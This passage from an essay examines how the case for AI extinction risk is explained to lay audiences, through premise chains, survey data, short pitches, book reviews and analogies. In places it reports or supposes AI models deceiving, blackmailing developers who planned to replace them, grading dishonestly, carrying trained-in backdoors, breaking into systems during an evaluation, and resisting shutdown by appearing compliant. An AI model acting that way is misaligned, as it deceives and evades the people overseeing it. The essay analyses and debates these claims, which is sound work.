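A long chain of premises also lowers the estimates of people who broadly agree with it. If a listener thinks each of the six premises is 60% likely, the total is under 5%, and even at 80% each it is only 26%. Carlsmith worried that any long list would produce a low total because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six. A commenter on *Draft report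 on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version he posted for discussion, pointed out that 5% means being about 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, and thought that was a lot of confidence.

### One chain or many routes

MIRI's essay argues that survival, not extinction, needs a long series of things to go right, because many paths lead to disaster for every one that leads somewhere good. On this basis, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), gives ruin a better than 90% chance within our lifetimes in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, where "disjunctive" means that any one of several things would be enough. MIRI's essay quotes a listener's account of a four-hour interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his host, Dwarkesh Patel, kept talking past each other. Patel thought extinction required many steps, any of which might fail, while Yudkowsky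 thought this was true of survival, and each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

If a catastrophe could happen in two independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With ten such ways it is about 40%, and a listener who finds a flaw in one of them has ruled out very little of the total risk.

But every route that involves a misaligned superintelligence requires someone to build one and requires it to be misaligned. A listener who thinks that neither will happen will reject all these routes at once, so the reply answers objections to a particular scenario but not objections to what the scenarios share. Carlsmith partly accepts the reply, since he calls his estimate a lower bound and gives examples of catastrophes that skip one of his premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He also warns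 that compressing an argument into very few premises can make it hard to see how much it requires. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes the opposite complaint, that Carlsmith's breakdown may bias readers towards estimates that are too low.

MIRI's author concedes that the number of ways to fail doesn't settle the matter either. NASA usually succeeds in launching rockets, even though many things have to go right. The outcome depends on how good people are at the task, which neither way of counting can show.

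### Where listeners drop out

Unfamiliar terms are the easiest problem to fix. Carlsmith calls his systems "APS systems" and discusses whether they are "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking). An online *Summary* of his report instead describes systems that could run companies, push forward political campaigns and advance science, without changing the argument.

Familiar words can do more harm, because listeners don't notice that they have misunderstood. One of Carlsmith's conditions is "strategic awareness", meaning that the system's model of the world shows fairly accurately what gaining power would lead to. A system could have such a model without feeling anything. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes the related claim that some AI systems "will be aware that they are AI systems". A newcomer could easily take either phrase as a prediction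 that computers will become conscious, and reject the argument because they don't believe that. The words "goal" and "want" can cause the same misunderstanding.

People can also mistake thought experiments for forecasts. Bostrom chose counting sand, an obviously harmless goal, to show that even a goal like that gives a system reason to seek power. Someone who takes the example as a forecast will object, correctly, that no company is going to build a system to count sand.

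An outsider who forecasts financial prices for a living and had read a good deal of Yudkowsky posted a long critique online. They understood the vocabulary and accepted that AI would probably become much smarter than people. They also understood and agreed with both principles, that being smart doesn't make a thing nice and that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, but they still weren't persuaded.

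The outsider objected that if a company gives the machine its goal, the company can choose a sensible one that protects people. The usual answer is that the example was simplified, and that training might leave a real system with a goal nobody can see. The outsider then asked how anyone could be more than 90% confident about what is inside an opaque box. They also doubted that intelligence could do so much by itself. If the cure for cancer were in the venom of a rare Alaskan tree toad, no amount of thought would reveal it without a long period of trials. Someone replied that the danger depended only on things that clearly can be done, like persuasion, hacking and warfare, and not on exotic inventions.

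The outsider also objected to the argument's length, calling the standard web pages on orthogonality and instrumental convergence "horrifically long" and saying that people who were over 90% sure shouldn't need so much space. Another commenter answered that a true claim may have no explanation that is both short and convincing, and that a layman who has heard a complete explanation is no longer a layman. The outsider granted this for quantum mechanics but thought that accurate forecasts usually do have short explanations. The outsider would have found 50% or 60% more believable than 90%, but still thought that even a 5% risk would probably make AI the largest extinction risk of the next five years, and wanted governments to take it extremely seriously.

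### The case for keeping the philosophy

Another forum commenter tried to explain the danger to their father, beginning with misaligned AI, the limits of current methods and the unintended effects of large-scale optimisation. The father took this as a warning about bad people. He concluded that giving powerful tools to people whose values differed from his was risky, but hardly a threat to everyone's existence. It helped when the commenter then said directly that the machines themselves might pursue goals nobody intended, even if no human meant any harm, and compared this to road builders destroying an anthill without hating ants.

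The commenter concluded that distilled versions of the core arguments work better than metaphors, and that an analogy should support a precise idea, not replace it. The story only partly supports this, because the first attempt was nearly all argument and failed, while the second combined a clearer statement with an analogy, so we can't tell which of the two helped. The story also covers only one conversation between relatives, but it does show a listener replacing the intended danger with a more familiar one until somebody stated the missing principle.

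Defenders of the philosophical version have better reasons than this anecdote. The argument covers systems that nobody has built yet, which matters when the feared system is far more capable than any that people can examine. It also doesn't depend on any one incident. A person who worries because of a particular laboratory test may stop worrying when the company fixes that behaviour, or when a critic shows that the test was artificial. But someone who understands why staying switched on is useful for many goals has a reason to expect the problem to return in another form. Finally, if a speaker describes a machine that resisted being replaced, a listener may ask why it would do that, and the philosophical argument offers an explanation that the incident alone doesn't.

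The argument is general enough that no single incident can undermine it, so a sceptic may think that no evidence could count against it. It also applies to future systems only to the extent that they have fairly stable goals and plan to achieve them. If companies build powerful systems that don't work like that, the argument is much weaker.

### Experts have trouble with it too

The evidence suggests that even people who build AI don't find the philosophical version easy, so unfamiliarity with computers is probably not the main obstacle. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey measured how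 well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had at most heard of each term.

| Term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if wiser and better informed) | 77% |
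| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. The abstract says that 21% "had heard of" it, which is a much more striking claim and doesn't match the results.

People who knew the safety terms were somewhat less likely to dismiss the danger. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with believing that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated. These correlations are modest, and by the calculations in Field's appendix, one of 0.22 is only just distinguishable from chance. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group had at most about 25 members,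 so 15% of it is three or four people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It could equally be that people who already worry about AI read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the study, and they knew the terms and worried more. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final part of the survey.

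The survey also tested whether reading changed the experts' views. Field randomly assigned each expert a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated Russell's explanation of alignment most favourably. Their concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect.

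The results are also somewhat encouraging for the philosophical version. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Many evidently accepted something like the idea without knowing the term. The same may be true of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Anyone who trains a neural network in the usual way does roughly this, yet 43% of the experts didn't really know the phrase. Unfamiliarity with a term is therefore weak evidence about whether someone could follow the argument.

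Researchers may still dislike how philosophers make the argument. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) reports a small pilot study in which Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts on AI safety to about 28 randomly chosen authors from major machine-learning conferences. These researchers preferred texts written for people like them, which were usually more technical and less philosophical. Field cites the finding as a preference for technical over philosophical material, but wrongly attributes it to about 100 interviews by Gates.

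Carlsmith's report was among the unpopular ones, but a commenter on Gates's post wondered how many participants had spent the hour or more needed to read it. The report was also one of the most direct about existential risk, so participants may have disliked its conclusion, length or style, and it isn't possible to tell from the pilot which of these mattered.

Researchers seem less resistant in conversation. Gates asked 97 of them about the alignment problem and AI systems' instrumental incentives, two of the main steps in the philosophical version. According to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% said five or six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This effect was self-reported, and there was no comparison group interviewed about something else. But an interviewer can notice when someone hears "goal" as "conscious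 desire" and correct the misunderstanding immediately, which isn't possible in a long report.

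## The plain version of the argument

The forum post *KISS AI Safety* puts the whole case for AI extinction risk into four sentences. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than us.
2. Nobody understands how the machines work.
3. The evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate.
4. If that stays true, we'll either lose control of our future or all die.

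A listener needs no theory to follow this. The author has nothing against technical terms, which let insiders exchange complicated ideas in a few words, but thinks they're unnecessary in public and hints that people use them partly to show off. (The hint is about "the Gray Tribe", an insiders' nickname that would puzzle most of the public.)

The author expects the pitch to work because listeners already know the story behind it. People have always imagined making something more powerful than themselves and losing control of it, and the author mentions the Bible and *The Terminator*, though people disagree about whether that film is useful for making the case. As evidence that the pitch works, the author gives no numbers, only experience of trying it, including on non-technical people. That's a fair reason to think people can follow the pitch, but someone who nods along to four sentences from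 a friend may not believe them or may soon forget them.

The author also claims that the pitch is simpler than the case about climate change, which requires explaining the greenhouse effect, and challenges readers to do that in four sentences. A commenter did so, explaining that carbon dioxide lets visible light through but blocks infrared. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, while the Earth loses energy mostly as infrared, so some of that energy stays. The planet warms until it loses as much energy as it receives, much as water rises in a sink with a half-blocked drain.

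Those sentences explain how carbon dioxide heats the planet, but the AI pitch doesn't explain how a dishonest machine would kill everyone. A climate campaigner who also skipped the mechanism could say that companies burn enormous amounts of fuel, that this is heating the planet, and that many people will die if it goes on. That version is no harder to follow than the AI pitch.

### One sentence at a time

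The claim about the companies is the easiest to check. According to Zhang, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all named human-level or superhuman AI as their goal and plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars or more on it. In July 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes him in her book review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, and insists that these companies aren't bluffing.

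But a company can spend a fortune on superintelligence and fail to build it. Piper thinks most people are calm about superintelligence because they don't really believe anyone will succeed. She guessed that the projects then under way would produce systems superhuman in some respects but far from superhuman in general. The pitch assumes success, while Zhang argues for it, partly by citing forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In 1997, he writes, experts thought it would take a century for computers to surpass people at the board game Go. As late as 2022, the median AI researcher in surveys expected to wait until 2027 for a system that could write simple functions in Python, a programming language.

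"Nobody understands how these machines work" is too strong, since researchers can read some of what happens inside a neural network. The pitch includes it because listeners would otherwise expect engineers to fix the machine. If engineers could find the part that makes it lie, the pitch's next sentence would only describe a fault they hadn't fixed yet.

By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence of AI models lying, cheating and manipulating. In some laboratory tests, models have blackmailed developers who were going to replace them. Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a newsletter post, describes a test in which Anthropic had its models grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when Anthropic told them that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, and 3% of the time when it told them that a good grade would. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another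 company's systems during a security evaluation.

The sentence is too broad, though, as a description of AI systems in general. Researchers design many of these tests to find out whether bad behaviour is possible, and sometimes they put it there themselves. *The Problem*, MIRI's long 2025 introduction to extinction risk, cites an Anthropic paper called "Sleeper Agents". The model in that study hid its instructions from evaluators and calculated, not very competently, when to lie to them, but the researchers had deliberately trained it to follow those instructions. A listener might also find the models' dishonesty in the grading test endearing, because they were apparently trying to spare somebody a punishment.

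The ending needs much more support than this. People lie, cheat and manipulate every day, usually to get money or avoid blame, and humanity has survived them. A chatbot that flatters its user isn't on course to kill anyone either. To kill us, a machine would have to pursue a goal beyond the conversation that conflicted with human survival, and be able to defeat us. Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith argue for these claims, so the pitch still depends on the philosophical version. A listener who accepts the ending has either supplied a similar argument or taken the speaker's word for it.

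It is also easier to argue that we could lose control of our future than that everyone could die. If companies and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that sometimes deceive them, people could lose control even if no system plans to take it. The pitch puts the two outcomes in one sentence, so evidence for loss of control can seem to support the claim about extinction. The phrase "if that stays true" is also too brief a treatment of whether companies can train the bad behaviour out.

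### Shortening an argument isn't explaining it

*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (2024) objects that people often shorten or simplify an argument written for insiders without asking which ideas a newcomer needs. "Yud" is Yudkowsky, whose essays are long and difficult.

One example is a short summary of the argument that we could end up in the position of the other apes. In it, an orangutan "uses a stick to control juice" while humans control the orangutan, and the question is whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The words are all familiar, but the author thinks the passage sounds as if aliens wrote it.

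The author's rewrite compares people with chimpanzees. Chimps are stronger and more agile, but people are more powerful because they're more intelligent, and can destroy the chimps' habitat or put them in zoos. The author then asks whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists. This version is clearer because it states the connection between intelligence and power, which readers of the original had to work out from the stick and the juice. But it loses the odd question about inventing humans, which one commenter preferred because it made them think about people inventing AI.

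In a post about the mistake of using jargon, the same author tried to rewrite an explanation of training and described a computer that learns to produce "desired outputs". Another commenter pointed out that "output" is a programmer's word and preferred a version by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which people keep tweaking random systems until the systems do what the people want.

A true detail can mislead people too. A friend of the author's made a poster to explain the difference between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and AGI. It showed a narrow AI learning chess by playing it, and an AGI inventing a chess program to use as a tool. The author's partner took this to mean that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. The author relied on instinct and on conversations with people outside the field, and hasn't tested any of the rewrites rigorously. A drama teacher who also hosts quiz nights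 replied that perhaps ten of the hundred or so people they regularly deal with would understand the examples after twenty seconds' attention.

The author suggests imagining that the explanation has succeeded and the listener now has to repeat the argument in their own words. Someone who had just heard the four-sentence pitch could probably say that big companies are building dishonest machines that nobody understands, and that it will end badly. That would be a good summary, but it doesn't explain why everybody would die.

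### What other plain versions keep

Zhang's essay includes the step about goals. Many readers accept that AI will become extremely capable, he says, but still picture an encyclopedia with superhuman knowledge. He answers that an AI adviser that tells a factory owner how to run the factory is useful, but one that handles the deliveries, improves the layout, and hires and fires the workers is worth far more. Companies and armies therefore have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals by themselves. This explanation uses ordinary words and an ordinary motive, and it needs no theory of agents. *The basic case for doom*, a blog article whose author complains about Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides, still includes a similar step about long-term goals.

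Zhang also gives two reasons why people might die. The first superhuman AIs might act to stop humans from building a rival. Or people might die as a side effect, for example if AIs made the whole world much colder or removed its atmosphere so that data centres would run more efficiently.

Zhang found six faults in earlier introductions to AI risk, including jargon, shadow-boxing, unnecessary details and overcomplicated analogies. His own essay also has some unnecessary details, because he couldn't make it entertaining without them. He thinks an ideal essay would answer objections so subtly that readers wouldn't notice, but he managed this for only a few objections.

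*Deadly by Default*, by Duncan Sabien, does the opposite and answers objections openly. Nearly all of its ten steps end with a reply to one. For example, Sabien answers the proposal to give an AI only the information relevant to its task by saying that we won't know what is relevant, just as a dog might see no reason why the people who supply its squeaky toys need to know where to find petroleum. This works well for a reader with a particular objection in mind, but it takes 8,000 words, and technical terms return. By the eighth step he is discussing whether an AI is a "satisficer" (a system that stops at good enough) or an "optimizer".

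*The Problem* also starts in plain language but later turns to jargon. MIRI explains goal-seeking with Stockfish, a chess program that always plays to win and changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it. Few people would say that Stockfish has feelings, so the example counters the idea that only a conscious machine could have a goal. A few pages later, though, the reader meets the terms "outer alignment", "inner alignment" and "loss function". The *Meta alignment communication guide* accepts that some jargon may be unavoidable for a new technology, but advises speakers to define each term immediately, without using more jargon, and to avoid introducing several terms together.

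The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gives the shortest version in *How to discuss AI Risks*. Its two-sentence pitch is that many experts expect AIs to be far smarter and more powerful than people soon, and that there's a good chance we won't be able to control them. The pitch relies on expert opinion and doesn't mention goals, lying or death. The rest of the advice is mostly about conduct, such as listening first, admitting uncertainty and offering some hope.

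The Center also recommends pointing to real incidents, including deepfake frauds that have tricked executives. But people commit those frauds, using AI as a tool, so a listener who starts from them may conclude that the danger is criminals using AI. That listener would still need an explanation of how AI could be dangerous even if no criminal were using it.

A writer can also honestly leave out the step about goals by claiming less. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre argues that AI will probably change every part of life faster than anything before it, and that rapid change is hard to steer when powerful countries, companies and individuals want different things. The result could therefore be very bad for people. This argument is easy to follow and doesn't depend on what goals AI has, but Lovre offers it only as a reason to think extinction is possible and doesn't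 estimate how likely it is.

### Three questions later

Suppose someone gives the four-sentence pitch to her uncle, a retired electrician. He picks up on "if that stays true" and asks why the companies don't just fix the lying. She could honestly answer, "They're trying, and they fix the cases they catch. But they mostly have to judge a machine by how it behaves, and the newer ones can sometimes tell when it's a test."

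That answer already relies on the general principle that many different things inside a machine could produce the same good behaviour in a test. Sabien compares this to children who learn to look obedient and then do as they please when nobody is watching. He warns readers not to take the comparison too far, because it can make them imagine a machine that is conscious and plotting.

The uncle accepts that the machine might keep lying, but says his brother-in-law lies too, and asks why the machine would want to kill anybody. She could answer, "It wouldn't have to want that. The companies want machines that can run a whole factory, and a machine like that is always trying to get something done. If it's the wrong thing, we might be in its way, or using something it needs."

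This is instrumental convergence without the name. Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes an even shorter answer from Yudkowsky, which repeats the anthill comparison with a skyscraper in place of the road. That answer doesn't explain why the machine would do anything on that scale, so she still needs the principle that more resources help with almost any goal.

Finally, he asks why they wouldn't just switch it off. "Today they could," she might say. "But the machine can't do whatever it's trying to do if it's switched off. A machine clever enough to see that has a reason to keep people happy until they can't stop it. Nobody knows how clever it would have to be."

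In her last sentence she admits a gap in the argument. Without that sentence the answer would be more frightening, but her uncle would be right to ask how she knew. Her three answers come to about 125 words and contain most of the philosophical version. If she had memorised only the pitch, she couldn't have answered his first question.

### Which simplifications do harm

Many simplifications are harmless. Calling neural networks "machines" or describing superintelligence as "smarter than us" doesn't mislead anyone in a way that matters. Some of the money mentioned in the opening sentence pays for data centres that run today's products, but a listener who learns this can still accept that companies are trying to build something smarter than people.

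The sentences about understanding and lying are riskier, because a listener can find exceptions on his own. He might read that researchers have worked out how a model handles some fact, which contradicts "nobody understands". He might ask a chatbot how to descale a kettle and get an honest answer, or discover that the blackmail happened in a made-up scenario. None of this weakens the argument for extinction risk much, but it gives him good reason to think that the speaker exaggerates. He will probably then suspect that the claim about extinction, which he can't check, is exaggerated too.

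Sabien anticipated this in a postscript, where he asks readers not to assume that a claim is false because they've found a flaw in his brief summary of it, since stronger versions exist in formal papers. That's a reasonable request to someone who plans to read the papers, but a stranger who has heard four sentences probably won't read them.

Replacing technical terms with everyday ones can also change the claim. The Center for AI Safety suggests "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" in place of "existential risk", though an existential catastrophe can leave people alive but permanently powerless. It also replaces "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". But a prison can control people without making them share the guards' goals, and alignment researchers hope to build AIs that share human goals. Both substitutes are probably good enough for a first conversation.

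A more serious fault is to leave out the disputed step when simplifying. In *The problem* (2025), MIRI warns that not knowing what a superintelligence would do doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. This is correct, and almost anyone can follow it. MIRI then says that most of humanity's tickets would be losing ones. But a lottery picks its winners at random, while companies train their systems deliberately and test the results. Informed people disagree about whether that training improves the odds enough, and the lottery analogy leaves this question out.

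The four-sentence pitch has the same problem in the words "we will either". Companies might fail to build superintelligence, or their safety measures might turn out to be enough. A more careful version might go like this:

> A few big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build machines smarter than us. They can't look inside the machines and tell you everything they will do. In tests, some of the machines have lied, cheated and tried blackmail. The companies want the next ones to get things done on their own. If those machines end up pursuing the wrong goal and we can't stop them, they could kill us all.

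This version is about 50% longer than the original and less dramatic. It still doesn't explain why a machine with the wrong goal would kill people, so the uncle would still ask his second question. But a polite chatbot, a discovery about the inside of a model or an artificial test wouldn't contradict it.

### A plain book with an unqualified title

The best-known attempt to reach the general public is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, whose title states its claim plainly. On Goodreads, about 73% of some 5,300 ratings were four or five stars, and 9% were one or two. Most of the people who rated it presumably chose to read a book with that title, so they don't represent the public well.

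Reviewers were less sure that the book was plain. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, found the core argument fairly intuitive but complained that the book mentions technical ideas such as model distillation without properly explaining them, then spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. He also called the writing smug. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought the book was more accessible than the pair's earlier work but "significantly less coherent", and that it didn't fully explain its premises.

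The book is also less like the four-sentence pitch than its title suggests. It puts the philosophical version into everyday words and stories, and includes relatively little about what machines have already done. Hashim wanted far more of the growing evidence about how AI systems behave. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables and analogies. These three critics have their own stake in the matter, since their opponents tell them that their work will destroy the world. But Hashim, who thinks the danger is real, makes much the same complaint.

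A commenter on Hashim's review replied that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages and that the book's website covers more, including why people keep other animals around. Piper was exasperated when she checked the website's notes for an important missing step and still had to reconstruct half the argument herself.

Her main criticism, however, is that the book "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states". She agrees that a superintelligence with long-term goals could defeat us if it didn't specifically want us to live. But she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for two assumptions they need. One is that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly, without long-term goals of its own. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. The Changing Lanes reviewer likewise thought the book never showed that a capable AI must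 come to want things, though he later cited Anthropic's grading test as a sign that this might be starting to happen.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the book's initials), a mostly sympathetic reviewer finds another gap. Even if a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, one might not arrive for decades, and by then researchers might have years of experience with fairly powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that such differences wouldn't save us, but the reviewer says they give almost no explanation why.

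According to Piper, Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty is a reason to stop. He argues that a plane with a 50-50 chance of crashing should be grounded before engineers run their tests. He and Soares are less certain about the timing than about the outcome. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings more money but the top one kills everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know which rung that is.

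MIRI also thinks bluntness works better. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes two camps that each believe what they say and also think it makes better publicity. The moderates want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might act if somebody stated the case clearly.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger seriously but thinks it much less likely, criticised the book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger argued that it's hard to be more than 90% confident in everything a hopeful view requires, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance and that he wasn't disputing one. Bensinger's figure might justify stopping,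 but not the title's claim that everyone dies. A commenter on *The Problem* made a similar point, writing that they'd be less critical if the essay concluded only that AI seems extremely dangerous and our survival uncertain.

An overconfident warning can still be correct. David Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can "still be right". The physicist Michael Nielsen, writing on Goodreads, found significant holes in the book but thought many of its arguments were probably correct. He expected people who disliked the conclusion to use the holes as an excuse to ignore the rest.

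MacAskill also worries about people who believe the book. They might decide that a worldwide ban will never happen and that nothing else is worth doing. He recalls seeking funding for AI safety from someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double charitable spending in the field. He failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered hopeless and rather stupid. MacAskill guessed that this impression came largely from an article Yudkowsky had written for *Time*.

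## Comparisons, scenarios and science fiction

People making any version of the case about AI risk soon use a comparison, such as builders who destroy an anthill or children who behave only while somebody is watching.

The forum post *Analogy bank for AI safety* shows how a comparison persuades, using cigarettes as its example. Cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI may do more harm than good too, so governments should regulate AI. In symbols:

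B ⇒ C

A ~ B

therefore A ⇒ C

A speaker might argue that governments regulate cigarettes, and that AI is similar enough to cigarettes in the ways that matter, so governments should regulate AI too. Comparisons like this work quickly because listeners already accept the familiar case. The argument depends on the similarity, though, and speakers often don't say which similarities they mean. Somebody could agree that AI and cigarettes might both do harm, but think that governments regulate cigarettes because they're addictive. For that person, the conclusion about AI doesn't follow.

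### Apes, chess, contraception and paperclips

The "second species" argument uses the example of chimpanzees, whose future depends on people because people are more intelligent. Stuart Russell called it "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. The example shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that is not hostile to it.

The gorilla comparison is imperfect because gorillas didn't make humans. One online commenter thought a sensible person would respond to the question about orangutans inventing humans by saying that they didn't. AI companies choose what their systems learn from, test them and can withdraw them from sale, while no ape had any say in how humans turned out. Gorillas are also close to extinction but still exist. The comparison therefore supports the claim that humans could lose control better than the claim that they could go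 extinct, which needs a further argument.

Chess helps explain why a machine could beat us without hating us or being conscious. Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the problem is competence, as it is for a person losing to a better chess program (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). Chess also helps with the question "how exactly would it kill us?" A beginner can be sure of losing to a top program without knowing which move will beat her, because if she could predict its moves, she would play as well as it does.

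The comparison assumes a lot, though. A chess program tries to win because its programmers defined winning for it, whereas whether an AI system would have a goal that conflicts with ours is one of the things in dispute. Both chess players start with the same pieces, but people would start with the power stations and the off switch. And being far better at a game doesn't always mean winning. Russell also told the senators about Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the weaker player's expected score is

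1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

or about one win in 300 games. Yet his group found that an average player could beat these programs with an unusual but legal style that wouldn't trouble a human opponent. So even a machine that looks unbeatable may have a blind spot. Somebody has to find it first, however, which probably takes many games, and people might not get many attempts against a superintelligence.

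The comparison with evolution explains how an AI could end up with a bad goal. Natural selection selected our ancestors only for how many descendants they left. It produced people who want sex, sweet food and company, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably. Then people invented contraception, and many use it to have sex without having children. Nate Soares treats this as his central analogy for AI. Training can reward one thing and produce a system that pursues another, without anyone noticing until circumstances change. The toy model had the same problem, because "2 becomes 6" fitted several rules.

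Quintin Pope, one of the more optimistic writers on AI, objects that this story is about two different groups of people, our ancestors on the savannah and humans today. A trained AI system keeps what it learned when its makers release it into new situations. But people today never learned on the savannah, and their brains have been learning from the modern world since birth. On his account, the modern human is a new training run, so the story doesn't show one trained system changing its behaviour in a new setting. Developers can also look ahead and notice problems to some extent, which evolution couldn't. And judged by reproduction, evolution hasn't failed badly so far, since there are more than eight billion of us. The comparison still shows that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a creature that cares about it, but it doesn't show how often that failure will happen when engineers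 are watching.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the most famous of the four and perhaps the most misleading. The machine uses up everything within reach, including us, to make more paperclips. An older version is the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell uses Midas's name for the general problem of giving a machine a fixed objective that leaves out something we care about. His real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies set it to maximise clicks, and he argues it learned to manipulate people so that they became easier to predict. He admits the evidence comes from theory and simulations, because the companies haven't allowed the experiments that would test his claim.

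Like the sand counter, the paperclip story shows that a harmless-sounding goal can be deadly. But in that story someone gave the machine its goal in words. Listeners who think of AI as ordinary software already believe it works this way, and the story reinforces that belief. They may conclude that the answer is to word the instruction more carefully. Russell thought the language models of 2023 were a worse case than Midas in this respect, because they might have picked up goals from the human writing they imitated, and nobody could find out which goals. The contraception example, for all its faults, explains that danger better, because nobody in it chose the wrong goal.

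### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

The researcher Ajeya Cotra once relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raise it. A critic of such comparisons wrote online that a golden retriever would have been just as valid as a chimpanzee, and that people choose the animal that suits their conclusion. He listed ten comparisons that writers had used for AI, including aliens, octopuses, an engineered virus, the Coca-Cola Corporation and a sorcerer's apprentice. He thought that they established almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, but left listeners feeling that they had a model of one.

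His point about the retriever is strong if the comparison is meant to show how likely the danger is. For that, you would need to look at every kind of animal people have raised, count how many turned on them, and then argue that AI belongs on the list. His point is weaker if the comparison only shows that good behaviour in youth doesn't prove good behaviour later, because one chimpanzee is enough to show that, however many friendly dogs there are. The critic accepts this use, since he objects to comparisons only when they replace an argument rather than explain an idea. In those cases, he'd like people to give the detailed argument instead.

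One reply was that he hadn't given one either. He expected AI systems to join society as helpful colleagues and friends, and called this a straightforward extension of current trends. A commenter answered that "straightforward" was also an intuition, and that at least an open analogy lets people see what the argument is. Another thought that few people can follow purely abstract reasoning, so speakers who gave up comparisons would lose their audience. This commenter suggested offering a rival comparison alongside one's own and explaining where AI falls between them. Cotra had done something like this in the same conversation when she considered the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps, and said the difference was that people wrote the rules Google Maps follows.

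It seems better to state the point of a comparison explicitly. If a speaker says "it's like raising a chimpanzee" and stops, listeners have to guess what is supposed to be alike. The claim "you can't tell from how it behaves now how it will behave when it's stronger than you" makes sense without the chimpanzee, and listeners can argue with it.

Comparisons may matter even more to lawmakers, because a comparison can suggest a law. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and describes what each brings to policymakers' attention. If they see AI as a product, for example, existing product safety rules seem to fit, although those rules may do nothing about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. If they see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, they focus on the race between states. Maas wants people to notice when they're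 using a comparison and to remember that others are available. He isn't asking them to stop using comparisons, and he doesn't think any of them is simply right or wrong.

Comparisons may have a modest effect on opinion. LawAI describes a 2011 study in which researchers called crime either a "beast" or a "virus". People who read about a beast leaned more towards policing and punishment, and people who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

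Listeners also bring their own metaphors for AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors people use in order to study public opinion, partly because people find it hard to put their views of something so complicated into words. Someone who already thinks of AI as a tool will hear the chimpanzee comparison as a response to that view.

### A story with dates in it

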